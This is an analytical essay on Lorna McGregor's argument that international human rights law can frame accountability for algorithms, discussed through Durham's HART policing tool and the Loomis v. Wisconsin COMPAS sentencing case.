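# Lorna McGregor on international human rights law as a framework for AI

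## Accountability for algorithms before 2019 and what McGregor found missing

Lorna McGregor is a human rights lawyer at the University of Essex who works on how governments and companies should answer for the algorithms they use. An algorithm is a set of rules for working something out, usually by computer. By the late 2010s, some American courts were consulting algorithmic risk scores when sentencing offenders, and lenders were using algorithms to grade borrowers. Councils in London reportedly had a tool that pooled records from several agencies to estimate a child's risk of neglect or abuse. In 2019, McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng argued that international human rights law already provided a framework for dealing with such systems. This law consists of the treaties, and the rulings and guidance interpreting them, that bind states to respect and protect people's rights.

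McGregor's earlier publications on human rights law deal largely with torture, state immunity and remedies for victims, which may be why she gives remedies so much attention in her writing on algorithms. Since October 2015 she has directed the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council originally funded the project with £4.7 million, according to the university's profile *Professor Lorna McGregor*.

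### Whom human rights law binds

The modern human rights system begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Two treaties of 1966 made its contents binding law, one covering civil and political rights and the other economic, social and cultural rights. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) explains that a state that joins such a treaty must respect rights by not interfering with them, protect people against abuse by others, and take steps to fulfil rights. By 2014, every state had ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties.

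The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) sets out states' duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty this expert body oversees. The Committee reads the treaty as binding every branch and level of government, so the actions of a police force or a town council can put the whole state in breach. Any restriction of a right must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. If someone alleges a violation, the state must investigate promptly through independent bodies. If the allegation is upheld, the state must stop the violation, make reparation to the person and take steps to prevent a repeat. Reparation generally includes compensation, and it can also include rehabilitation or a public apology. McGregor, Murray and Ng summarize these obligations as a duty to prevent violations, monitor for them, hold those responsible to account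 and provide a remedy.

The treaty applies to private companies only indirectly, through the state's duty of due diligence. The state must take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the harm that private parties do. Because this duty concerns the state's own conduct, a lender's discriminatory credit score does not by itself put the government in breach, but the government may well be in breach if it has no law against such scoring or never enforces the one it has.

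For companies, the main text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), 31 principles that the Harvard professor John Ruggie developed over six years and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed. They set a "global standard of expected conduct" for every company, whatever its size or industry. Due diligence has a second meaning here, the process by which a company finds out how its activities affect people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether that worked and reports on it. A company that has caused harm should also help to put it right.

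The Principles set expectations for companies but create no new obligations in international law. Human rights treaties generally place duties only on states, which ratify them, and the Principles are not a treaty, so even states cannot ratify them. Their commentary separates a company's responsibility to respect rights from its legal liability, which depends largely on national law. The United Nations nonetheless rejects the word "voluntary", because national laws and commercial contracts often contain parts of the same standard and because the public may punish a company that ignores it. That is fair, but the consequences still depend heavily on the country. Where the law is weak, a company that disregards the Principles may face little more than embarrassment. In 2011, states also had no general duty to regulate what their companies did abroad, which left a gap in the oversight of firms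 that sell software worldwide.

A council that buys a risk-scoring tool from a software firm, for example, is part of the state, so it owes duties directly to the families it scores. The firm owes them no duties under the treaty, but the UN expects it to examine how its product affects people's rights. The state must also oversee the firm's work, because it keeps its own obligations when it contracts out a service.

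### Transparency and its limits

Algorithmic accountability means making those who build or use an algorithm answer for its effects, and giving redress to the people it harms. Lawyers and computer scientists had been writing about it for several years before the Essex group did. *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (McGregor, 2018) cites, among other works, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's 2014 article on due process for automated predictions and Joshua Kroll and colleagues' "Accountable Algorithms" (2017). Much of this writing dealt with one part of the problem, seeing and understanding how a system works.

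Transparency in this sense could include disclosing why an agency wanted the system, what data it uses, how much each item counts, how the system has changed since launch and what part humans play in the result. If an algorithm cuts someone's social care, that person can hardly appeal without knowing what the algorithm took into account. An auditor will also struggle to find discrimination in a system they can't inspect.

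McGregor, Murray and Ng accept this and call transparency necessary, but they doubt that it is always achievable and say it would not be enough.

Some of the obstacles they list come from interests in secrecy. Companies treat their code as a trade secret and may refuse to reveal it. One suggestion is to show the code to an independent reviewer, such as an ombud, but not to the public. Disclosure can also defeat a system's purpose. A tax authority that publishes what triggers an audit helps evaders avoid one, and security screening has the same problem. The law also sometimes restricts disclosure of sensitive data.

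Other obstacles come from the technology. A machine-learning algorithm derives its own rules from examples, and those rules need not resemble human ones. The 2019 article gives the example of a program that sorts letters in a post office. A person recognises a handwritten 2 by the curve of the strokes, while the program uses the arrangement and intensity of shaded pixels. Some systems continue to learn while in use, so the same input may later produce a different output, and an earlier disclosure may describe rules that no longer apply. Many applications also chain together several algorithms, each built by a different team or contractor. When an official makes the final decision after seeing an algorithm's score, it is hard to tell how much the score influenced the decision.

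Explaining a complex system also takes money and expertise, and a body that chose the system because it was cheap may not want to pay for either. Some writers proposed technical help, such as using a blockchain (a shared ledger that records transactions) to trace which data points fed into a decision. That might show a claimant where the data came from and what weight it carried, but not whether the decision was lawful.

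Some of these obstacles are harder to overcome than others. A legislature can override trade secrecy or make disclosure a condition of public contracts. Gaming is a serious worry only where people can change their behaviour to fool the system. Systems that keep changing, or whose rules no one can put into words, are harder to deal with because ordering disclosure does not produce an explanation.

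### Five gaps

McGregor, Murray and Ng find that five things would still be missing even if all those obstacles were removed and a claimant could easily understand how the system works.

The debate had no agreed meaning of harm. "Bias" could be a statistical term or a loose word for unfairness, and writers who used it often didn't make clear when bias becomes unlawful. A company that defines harm for itself may adopt "community values" that protect privacy but overlook freedom of expression or discrimination. A narrow definition can miss harms in credit scoring, where lenders had begun to consider social media activity and shopping habits, which may be linked to race or gender. One person's poor score could also lower the scores of neighbours and friends. The article compares this to redlining, the past practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods where ethnic minorities lived. An audit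 that checked only the accuracy of the applicant's own data might find nothing wrong.

Proposals also tended to deal with only one part of the process. The three authors want to consider the whole algorithmic life cycle, from conception through design and development to use, because a choice at one stage can rule out options at another. If developers build in no means of comparing outcomes between groups, the agency that later uses the tool may be unable to find out whether it discriminates. It also matters whether the algorithm makes the final decision or only informs it.

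A university team may design a tool that a company develops and a police force uses. States and companies have different responsibilities, which also vary with the part each plays at each stage. Unless the division of responsibilities is clear from the outset, everyone involved can blame someone else.

When researchers found bias in an algorithm, the usual remedy was to correct it. Under human rights law, an effective remedy must give the person harmed access to justice and reparation, and include steps to prevent a repeat. Correcting the algorithm provides only the last of these, so it does nothing for someone who has already lost a home because of a faulty score.

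Finally, most accountability came after the fact. McGregor, Murray and Ng want it to begin at a system's conception. Other writers had begun to ask whether designers could build ethical values into algorithms, which the three call a welcome start that needs to go further.

Of the five criticisms, the one about timing largely follows from the one about the life cycle, since anyone who attends to conception and design is already acting before harm occurs. McGregor and her co-authors mostly argue that others had some of the necessary elements but had not combined them. Impact assessments for algorithms already existed, for instance, but they concentrated on privacy and discrimination. The criticism about remedies seems the strongest of the five, because even perfect transparency could leave an injured person without a remedy.

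The Essex project had already taken a wide view of harm in its December 2018 report, *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights at 70*. In it, McGregor, Ng and colleagues (2018) described privacy and equality as "gatekeepers", meaning that interference with either can lead to violations of many other rights. They urged states and companies to apply human rights standards both to systems already in use and to the AI policies and regulation being developed. They also noted how little outsiders could see, citing a UN expert on extreme poverty who had found it difficult even to map where Britain's main welfare benefit used automation.

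### The decision to adopt a technology

Much of the accountability debate took the use of algorithms as given and focused on how to control them. McGregor questioned the earlier decision to adopt them, in a response she wrote alone to a long article by the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti. The European Journal of International Law published her response in 2018, along with one other and Benvenisti's rejoinder, "Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances".

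Benvenisti (2018), in *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology*, traced how scholars since the mid-1990s had tried to make international organisations accountable, mainly through communication with the people their decisions affect. These methods depend on a two-way exchange, which is absent when a machine decides from raw data. Benvenisti thought the existing legal tools were poorly suited to such decisions.

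McGregor shared the worry but thought lawyers usually responded too late, accepting the technology and then adjusting their principles to manage it. In McGregor's view, a public body that adopts a technology is making a choice about how to govern and should have to justify it like any other. McGregor's main example is discretion. An official with discretion can weigh a person's particular circumstances, while an algorithm works from patterns across a population. If a public body announced that its staff would stop using their discretion, people would demand reasons. But when it installs software that has much the same effect, the change can pass for a "technological upgrade". McGregor does not think the problem is resolved by a human in the loop, meaning a person who makes the decision with the algorithm's output as one input, because the algorithm still changes how discretion operates.

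McGregor borrows her refugee example from the legal scholar Fleur Johns. Two guides from the 1990s on determining who is a refugee gave computers a limited, supporting role in a process that Johns called "complex, creative and intensely human". The UN refugee agency later turned to biometric registration, which identifies people by bodily features such as fingerprints. McGregor thinks this radically changes the nature of the decision-making, and a reviewer who checked only the scanners' accuracy would miss the change. Johns also warned that people may reject international authority when they cannot understand how an institution exercises it. McGregor therefore sees open scrutiny as necessary for public trust as well as accountability.

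McGregor's policing example suggests that the decision to use software could cause harm even if the software is free of bias. Predictive policing uses data to forecast crime, and critics have concentrated on privacy, discrimination and profiling. McGregor adds that officers who follow instructions on a tablet may draw less on their own experience and have less contact with the public, so that "tablet policing" displaces community policing. A force with a shrinking budget might also cut other work to pay for the technology. McGregor presents these as concerns and offers no evidence that forecasting tools had drawn officers away from the public, so the example illustrates a possible harm that a narrow review could overlook.

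McGregor does not assume that automation always makes things worse. A 2018 report by Future Advocacy and the Wellcome Trust suggested that automating routine paperwork could give health workers more time with patients. It also said that further automation might reduce the number of health workers needed. McGregor concludes that those who review a decision to automate should also consider its likely later effects.

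McGregor wants an organisation to explain why it needs the change and how the change serves the principles behind its mandate, with consultation and review. She notes that opportunities to challenge an organisation's assumptions often come after it has decided to adopt the technology, when the only thing left to discuss is how to limit the damage. But public bodies buy new tools all the time, and few people would want a public inquiry into each. McGregor's seven-page reply gives good reasons for treating biometric registration differently from a new spreadsheet, but no test for the many systems in between.

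## The 2019 proposal to apply human rights law from design to use

McGregor, Murray and Ng propose international human rights law as a way to fill the gaps they had found. They begin by saying that an algorithm does harm when its use violates a right that states have already agreed to protect. This definition gives developers in different countries the same list of rights to work from. Developers can also look up what each right means in the decisions of courts and UN committees, which they can't do for a word like "unfairness".

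### Bias and unlawful discrimination

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is consistently too high or too low, which may be lawful. Discrimination in law is narrower than statistical bias. Direct discrimination occurs when an organisation treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended that result.

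Credit scoring shows why indirect discrimination matters so much with algorithms. Lenders traditionally looked at data such as repayment history, but when they cannot measure what they want to know, they may use a proxy, which is data that stands in for it. If a lender deletes race from its records but lets its model learn from where applicants shop, and shopping habits differ between ethnic groups, the model may still mark down many applicants from a minority. The lender will probably answer that the extra data makes its predictions more accurate. In law, that answer is an attempt at justification, so even though the lender deleted race from its records, it has to show that the gain is real and that it could not get similar accuracy in a less damaging way.

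A poor score can also make it harder to get a home or a job, so McGregor, Murray and Ng count housing and employment rights among those at risk. They make a similar point about risk scores in sentencing, where critics had concentrated on reports of bias against ethnic minorities. A score that helps to send someone to prison also affects the right to liberty, and if the defendant can't find out how the software produced it, the right to a fair trial is in question too. Such a tool might therefore be unlawful even if it had no racial disparities.

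Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, likewise argues that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness. These definitions are still easier for a judge to use than for an engineer. The lender cannot learn from them how large a gap between groups is too large, or which of several statistical measures of fairness to apply.

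### Duties at each stage

The main practical tool in the 2019 article is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect all human rights, not only privacy or equality. McGregor, Murray and Ng want developers and users to repeat it throughout the algorithmic life cycle. During design, the developer examines how the algorithm is likely to work and looks for doubtful assumptions, while it can still change the design or abandon the project if it cannot resolve the concerns. Once the system is in use, the organisation running it assesses how it actually affects people. This assessment depends on the monitoring that the developers built in, and is of little use unless someone has the power to change the system in response.

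Some AI companies had set up internal committees that could coordinate this work. The three authors see a role for them but also want independent oversight, as human rights law already requires for state surveillance. For algorithms that inform public decisions, they suggest a statutory body with enough money and its own technical experts. It could help decide whether an agency may use an algorithm for a particular purpose at all. The UK had recently created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but they did not count it as effective oversight because it could only give advice.

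People who believe that an algorithm has harmed them often have no way to prove it. McGregor, Murray and Ng therefore suggest broad rules on standing, the right to bring a claim, so that a person with a reasonable suspicion can get a hearing. A company or agency may run its own complaints process, though people disagree about whether claimants should have to use one that is not independent. The state must still provide access to the courts and to complaints bodies such as ombuds.

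If the complaint succeeds, the organisation has to repair the system and give the person an effective remedy. The article suggests that algorithms might themselves deliver remedies, but doesn't explain how. One can imagine a benefits agency searching its records for everyone a faulty rule had underpaid.

### HART, from design to withdrawal

Durham police, in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to predict whether people they had arrested would reoffend. McGregor, Murray and Ng mention it as an example of joint development by a university and a public body, but they do not assess it. Enough information about HART is public to apply their stages to it.

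*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model worked. Statisticians at Cambridge and the force built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 predictors, mostly about criminal history, to rate suspects as high, moderate or low risk. Suspects rated moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution that aimed to reduce reoffending. One of the paper's four authors worked for the force and another at Cambridge, so it is partly an insiders' account, though a fairly candid one.

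An assessment at conception that covered only privacy and equality would have missed much, because the forecast could affect whether someone went to court. The campaign group Fair Trials goes further in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, where its legal and policy officer argues that predicting people's behaviour and punishing them for it is incompatible with the presumption of innocence. That seems too sweeping for a tool that also gave some suspects a way to avoid prosecution, but an assessment of all rights would have had to address the argument.

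The choice of predictors raised the same problem as the lender's shopping data. According to The Independent's *Durham Police to use AI to predict future crimes of suspects*, the model considered gender and postcode. The force also paid the data company Experian for postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Low Income Workers". Using postcodes carried another risk, according to a 2017 study of HART quoted by Fair Trials. If police concentrated on areas with high forecasts, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would shape later versions of the model. Under McGregor, Murray and Ng's approach, the force should have justified using this information or removed it before using the tool on anyone.

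Durham did build in some monitoring. Officers had to make their own forecast whenever they used HART, so that researchers could compare it with the model's. In early results, the two forecasts agreed only 55.5% of the time. In 2016, an independent validation study tested HART on almost 15,000 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it. HART was 62.8% accurate, compared with the 68.5% estimated during construction. Among people who went on to a high-risk outcome, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 52.7%.

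These figures do not show whether the tool discriminated. To find out, the force would have had to compare errors between ethnic groups and look closely at people the model wrongly rated as high risk, since that was the mistake that could keep a suspect out of Checkpoint.

Oswald and colleagues stress that HART was advisory. Officers kept their discretion and often had information that the model lacked, because it used only Durham's own records. They also proposed ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police forces with questions about accuracy, explanation and how people learn that the police have used an algorithm. The questions are good, but police forces use them to assess themselves.

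HART falls furthest short on complaints and remedies. Figures that Fair Trials obtained through a freedom-of-information request show 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people, with 3,292 ratings of high risk. The group could not establish whether suspects ever learned that an algorithm had influenced their case, or whether they could appeal. Broad standing can help people only if they know an algorithm was used, so a duty to notify them would have to come first. Durham had also not released the number of people it charged after an assessment, which makes it hard for an outsider to find anyone who might deserve reparation.

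The force stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refining the model and to comply with ethical and legal oversight, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Contrary to the force's account, Fair Trials gives 2021 as the end date. A study that followed people for two years after they entered custody in 2016 or 2017 found that HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%.

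Fair Trials compared the model's result to flipping a coin. This is a little unfair, because with three risk categories, random guessing would be right only about a third of the time. But an advantage of 1.6 percentage points over the officers is a small benefit for the cost of proper oversight. Withdrawing the tool protected future suspects but didn't help anyone it had already misjudged.

Police and courts have since turned to many other systems. Northumbria University (2026) identified 70 AI tools in use, on trial or under development across criminal justice in England and Wales, and concluded that adoption was outpacing the rules.

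### Dividing responsibility between developer and purchaser

Durham helped to build its own tool, but many public bodies buy theirs. McGregor, Murray and Ng say that a developer who intends to sell an algorithm must consider how later users may use it. That may mean specifying the circumstances it is meant for, the data it needs and how accurate its results are. They say the purchaser must follow those specifications, carry out its own impact assessment, and repeat the assessment if it changes how it uses the system.

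The purchaser is responsible if it misuses the product and the developer has done its part. If the purchaser has acted properly and the problem comes from the developer's failure, responsibility "lies with the developer not the purchaser".

This is a sensible way to settle a dispute between the two organisations. It works less well for the injured person when the purchaser is a public body such as a police force, because the treaties bind the force but not the firm. If the force could defend itself by blaming the firm, the victim would lose a binding claim against the force and have only a non-binding expectation of the firm. It makes more sense to hold the force answerable to the victim and let it recover the cost from the firm.

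The article also leaves open what happens if both sides comply and someone is still harmed. Suppose a hospital buys a well-tested program for ranking patients by urgency and follows every instruction, but the program underrates patients with a rare combination of conditions. McGregor, Murray and Ng quote guidance from the UN human rights office that may help. Some duties of prevention are duties of result, which a state meets only if no violation occurs, while others require it to take all necessary steps. A public hospital might therefore breach a duty of result even though nobody was careless. They also write that people affected by indirect discrimination are entitled to a remedy even if it was unintentional.

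The patient's position is weaker against a private hospital. The government may have met its duty of due diligence by passing and enforcing sensible laws, and the UN Guiding Principles give the patient no enforceable claim against the hospital. National law could fill the gap by making companies liable without fault or by setting up a compensation fund, but the 2019 article proposes neither.

The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, such as a language model that customers can adapt to thousands of tasks, because its developer cannot meaningfully list the intended circumstances of use. The purchaser knows the use but may know little about how the model works or what data went into it. The 2019 article does not treat unpredictability as an excuse, and suggests that going ahead despite it may increase responsibility.

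Applied here, the rule would require the developer to test for the uses it can foresee, tell customers what it has not tested, and keep monitoring the model after release. A customer that used the model for benefit claims, for example, would have to assess that use itself and abandon it if the developer would not supply enough information. This seems a reasonable extension of the rule, but McGregor, Murray and Ng do not spell it out, and a small council may lack the expertise to meet the customer's requirements.

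### Whether the existing law is clear enough

McGregor, Murray and Ng acknowledge that human rights law is no "panacea" and claim only to offer an "organizing framework" into which technical and legal measures can fit. Human rights law does not directly bind companies, their responsibilities under it are still developing, and enforcement is uneven when a firm operates in many countries. Some problems also belong to other fields, such as data protection law. The best reply to the objection that companies are not directly bound is that states do have binding duties and can turn what the UN expects of companies into national law, although this works only where governments are willing.

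Other critics find human rights too Western, too individualistic, too narrow or too abstract to guide AI. Nathalie Smuha's paper *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance* (2021) sets out these criticisms and rejects them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) summarizes Smuha's replies from an earlier version of the paper. Smuha answers the charge of Western bias by saying that countries from around the world agreed to the Universal Declaration. This is not a strong argument on its own, because much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948. Every state has since ratified at least one of the core treaties, which is better evidence against the charge.

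Smuha responds to the criticism that human rights are too individualistic by arguing that protecting individuals also benefits society, since healthy and educated people are better able to care about the common good. This does not fully address credit scores that spread disadvantage through a neighbourhood, where each person's loss may be too small or too well hidden to bring to court. Governments increasingly enforce rights between individuals and companies, even though the treaties address states, which responds to the criticism that human rights are too narrow.

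Smuha regards abstraction as a strength, because a broad principle can cover a technology its drafters did not foresee. Courts and legislatures can turn the principle into firmer rules as they apply it. But Smuha warns that a rights-based framework may fall short unless someone clarifies how the rights apply to AI, writes specific rules where they are needed and strengthens enforcement. The framework also needs a society whose institutions make rights possible.

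Lottie Lane's *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2022) examined 99 laws, guidelines and other initiatives from before June 2022 to assess how far they clarified human rights standards for AI. Many affirmed that human rights apply to AI, but few specified what governments or companies should do about it. The binding ones dealt almost entirely with privacy and data protection, the main exception being the AI Act that the EU was then considering. Rights to food, education and health received much less attention, although in 2019 McGregor, Murray and Ng had called for assessments of every right.

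Lane supports a human rights approach, and the best reply to the survey's criticism is in the survey itself, which shows that some of the missing detail already exists in documents that are not about human rights. Denmark, for example, has required large companies since 2021 to publish a policy on data ethics or explain why they have none. Some ethics guidelines also give more detail than human rights law does on how to make a system transparent. However, a company may find several overlapping standards and not know which to follow.

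In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), Yuval Shany finds much the same gap three years later. International documents on AI tend to state general principles or set very technical rules, with little at an "intermediate level of specificity". Existing rights also cover some problems only in part. For example, courts must give reasons for their judgments, but there is no general right to an explanation of an algorithm's decisions. It can also be hard to assign responsibility when many firms contribute to one system. Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights, which would at first be soft law, meaning influential but not binding.

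These findings count against the 2019 article's statement that human rights law "clearly sets out" the measures everyone should take. The law is clear about the broad steps, such as assessing a system and compensating its victims, but does not settle many of the choices within them. McGregor, Murray and Ng partly anticipated this when they said that others would need to refine the specifics. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project's *Algorithmic Accountability* identifies practical guidance for states and businesses as the next step in the project's research.

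The world may not need a new bill of rights. Some of the experts Shany consulted preferred to let judges and scholars develop existing law gradually, with separate standards for different sectors. National courts had already begun to do so. In 2020, for example, a Dutch court relied on the right to privacy in ruling against a law that let the government use AI to profile people in the welfare system. Shany doubts that gradual development can be fast enough. Few such cases arise, partly because private companies build most AI while human rights law mainly binds states. Shany also thinks elected bodies have a better claim than judges to create new norms, and worries that courts will stretch rights such as privacy until their limits are unclear.

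The gradual approach leaves people waiting for the right case to arise. But a soft-law bill would not bind companies either, at least at first. Shany points out that the Universal Declaration and the UN Guiding Principles both began as soft law and later led to binding rules. The 1966 treaties came 18 years after the Declaration, and the EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence came 13 years after the Guiding Principles.

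## Decisions that the 2019 article would not leave to an algorithm

In *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability*, McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019) find that human rights law already rules out some uses of algorithms. Before anyone designs an algorithm, they want the organisation to ask whether it may use one at all, and to ask again as the work goes on. Some of the bans they describe last only until someone fixes a fault, while others are permanent.

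### Tasks that people may not do either

An organisation may not use an algorithm to get around human rights law. This rules out tools that discriminate by accident as well as tools built to discriminate. If the discrimination was accidental, the organisation may use the tool again once it has stopped the tool from discriminating.

The article would keep some tasks off limits to algorithms, however well the software works. Researchers at Stanford University took photographs from a dating site and inferred each person's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners they sought. They then tested whether a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, could detect orientation from the face alone, and concluded that it did so more accurately than people. The researchers said they wanted to alert the public to the risk that someone might use the technology this way. Critics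 objected that it could expose people to abuse and even endanger their lives.

McGregor and colleagues object to using an algorithm to determine someone's sexual orientation, however accurate the algorithm is. Human rights law treats sexual orientation as something people identify for themselves, so in general nobody else may determine it for them. If officials may not make this decision themselves, they may not delegate it to software.

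That is hard to dispute, but it helps only where the law already forbids a person from doing the same thing. Some acts that are harmless when done occasionally become worrying when software does them to a whole population. An officer on patrol may recognise a face in a crowd, but a network of cameras could recognise every face in a city.

### Reasons specific to the person

McGregor and colleagues argue that an algorithm may never decide a sentence, a bail application or parole by itself. They start from the ban on arbitrary interference, meaning a restriction of someone's rights without adequate reasons. Before a state detains a person, it needs reasons specific to that person. A risk-scoring algorithm uses correlations in a group, so a person gets a high score if people with the same characteristics have often reoffended. The correlation doesn't establish why those people reoffended, and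 it takes no account of what this person may choose to do. A court that relied on the score alone would be detaining someone because of how other people had behaved, and they conclude that this must count as arbitrary.

Suppose 100 people receive the same score and 60 of them later reoffend. A prison service could use that score to plan how many places it needs on a rehabilitation course. But 40 people will not reoffend, and nobody can tell from the score which 40. A court that detained all 100 could give those 40 only the same reason it gave the other 60. A better model might identify a group in which 90 of 100 reoffend. The court would then detain fewer people by mistake, but it would have no better reason to give the other ten.

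One objection is that judges generalise too. A judge who treats 12 earlier arrests as a bad sign relies on what people with 12 arrests usually do, often guided only by memory and instinct. The algorithm also uses facts about the defendant, so a risk score can provide a specific reason if any such fact counts as one. If a specific reason has to be free of generalisation, most judges can't give one either.

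The argument is stronger if it is about what the decision-maker can take into account. Suppose a burglar with a long record has recently lost the use of his legs. A model with no input for injuries will give him the same score as before, while a judge can hear about the injury and change the decision. McGregor makes a similar point about discretion in the reply to Benvenisti. McGregor and colleagues do not put their 2019 argument this way, but this version preserves their conclusion without requiring judges to stop learning from experience.

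American judges and scholars had been debating a similar question, and several of them appear in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's ruling on the use of a risk score in sentencing. Eric Holder, as US attorney general, had warned that sentencing people on the basis of their education or neighbourhood could undermine "individualized justice". The Wisconsin court worried more about judges who relied on intuition. It cited a 2010 decision in which Indiana's supreme court found that risk tools helped judges weigh the facts about an offender.

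The disagreement is sharper over gender. Sonja Starr, a law professor, pointed out that a tool using gender will always give a man a higher risk score than an otherwise identical woman. Melissa Hamilton, another legal scholar, thought it unjust to leave gender out when predicting reoffending, and the Wisconsin court agreed that a gender-neutral tool would misjudge both sexes. But the law can forbid a distinction even when accurate statistics support it. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite officials' supporting figures.

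The ban in the 2019 article may also be too wide. Its premise is about detention, but a bail decision can also free someone. If a court automatically released everyone with a low score and sent the rest to a judge, nobody would be in prison because of the score alone, yet the article as worded forbids this too. It also requires some human involvement in any decision that "directly affects an individual's rights". Taken literally, that covers a program that calculates a state pension from the claimant's own contribution record, although the program only applies a legal rule and predicts nothing.

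The article's examples are tools that score people on a set of recorded factors. A language model can read the burglar's whole file, including the medical report, and write an explanation that mentions his injury. The objection that it ignores his circumstances is then much weaker, but the court would still need to know whether the explanation reflected what had produced the recommendation.

### Loomis and the COMPAS score

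Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, alleging that he had driven the car. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three.

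The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still called them "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation. The sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs each factor, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected to COMPAS's use of group data and gender. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

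*SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), from the Wisconsin State Public Defender, reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 7–0 against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing. The justices accepted that he could not examine how the scores were calculated. But he had seen the scores and could check the 21 questions and answers listed with them, including one that recorded 12 arrests. The justices thought this was enough as long as judges observed certain limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but they may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

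The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also required written warnings in every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score. The warnings must state that Northpointe, the tool's developer, keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. They must also mention studies that questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. In one such study, the news organisation ProPublica analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool was far more likely to overrate the risk of black defendants than of white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis.

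The ruling appears consistent with the limit that McGregor and colleagues set, because a judge may consult the score but not let it determine the sentence. But they think the safeguards are too weak. The warnings give a judge reasons to discount the score but no method for doing so, and the judge never has to exclude it. Loomis could check the inputs and the score, but neither he nor an independent body could examine how the score was calculated. They also worry that calling these tools "evidence-based" makes them seem more objective than a judge's own view. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal note on the case, likewise argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's due process rights.

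The court's reading of the record supports their concern. The court found that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight", and it relied heavily on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without it. The judge may have sincerely believed this and still been wrong, and an appeal court cannot check. The same uncertainty counts against the 2019 article, which treats the score as having had a significant bearing on Loomis's liberty, although nobody has shown that it changed his sentence.

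Two of the justices also had reservations. Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that seems almost impossible to enforce. Shirley Abrahamson complained that the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked, and that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. She wanted sentencing judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

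### Whether a human in the loop corrects the score

McGregor and colleagues describe how social media companies used algorithms to flag posts that might promote terrorism or hatred, while human moderators made the final decision. This helped to protect posts that were offensive but lawful. But they argue that having a person involved isn't enough, because if that person always follows the algorithm, the algorithm is in effect the sole decision-maker.

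The 2019 article gives several reasons why a judge might defer to an algorithm's risk score. The judge may assume that software is neutral, or may not understand it well enough to know how much weight the score deserves. A judge who overrules the score also has to explain why. And if a judge releases someone with a high score who then commits a crime, everyone can see the warning that the judge ignored. A judge who detains someone harmless faces much less risk of blame, because nobody finds out what that person would have done.

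How often people overrule a score does not show whether they are reviewing it properly. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool did not take into account. A department whose staff disagreed that often could not tell from the figure alone whether the tool was usually right or the staff usually deferred to it. It would have to follow up the cases in which they disagreed.

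Durham's experience with HART suggests what such a comparison might show. Officers there often disagreed with the model, but in the two-year study they were right slightly less often than it was. If both results cover the same people, letting the officers overrule the model would have corrected some of its mistakes and introduced slightly more new ones. The officers were making their own forecasts, so the results are better evidence of their judgement than of their willingness to contradict a machine. Still, they give reason to doubt that human review makes decisions more accurate. The better argument for human review is that a person can listen to the suspect and give reasons.

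### Systems whose effects nobody can predict

McGregor and colleagues reject, as a starting point, some writers' suggestion that people should bear less responsibility for an algorithm whose behaviour they can't predict. An organisation that deploys such an algorithm knows beforehand that it can't foresee the effects. Because people chose to deploy it anyway, their duty to avoid violating rights still applies, even if they intended no harm. The article adds that this choice might bring "heightened responsibility".

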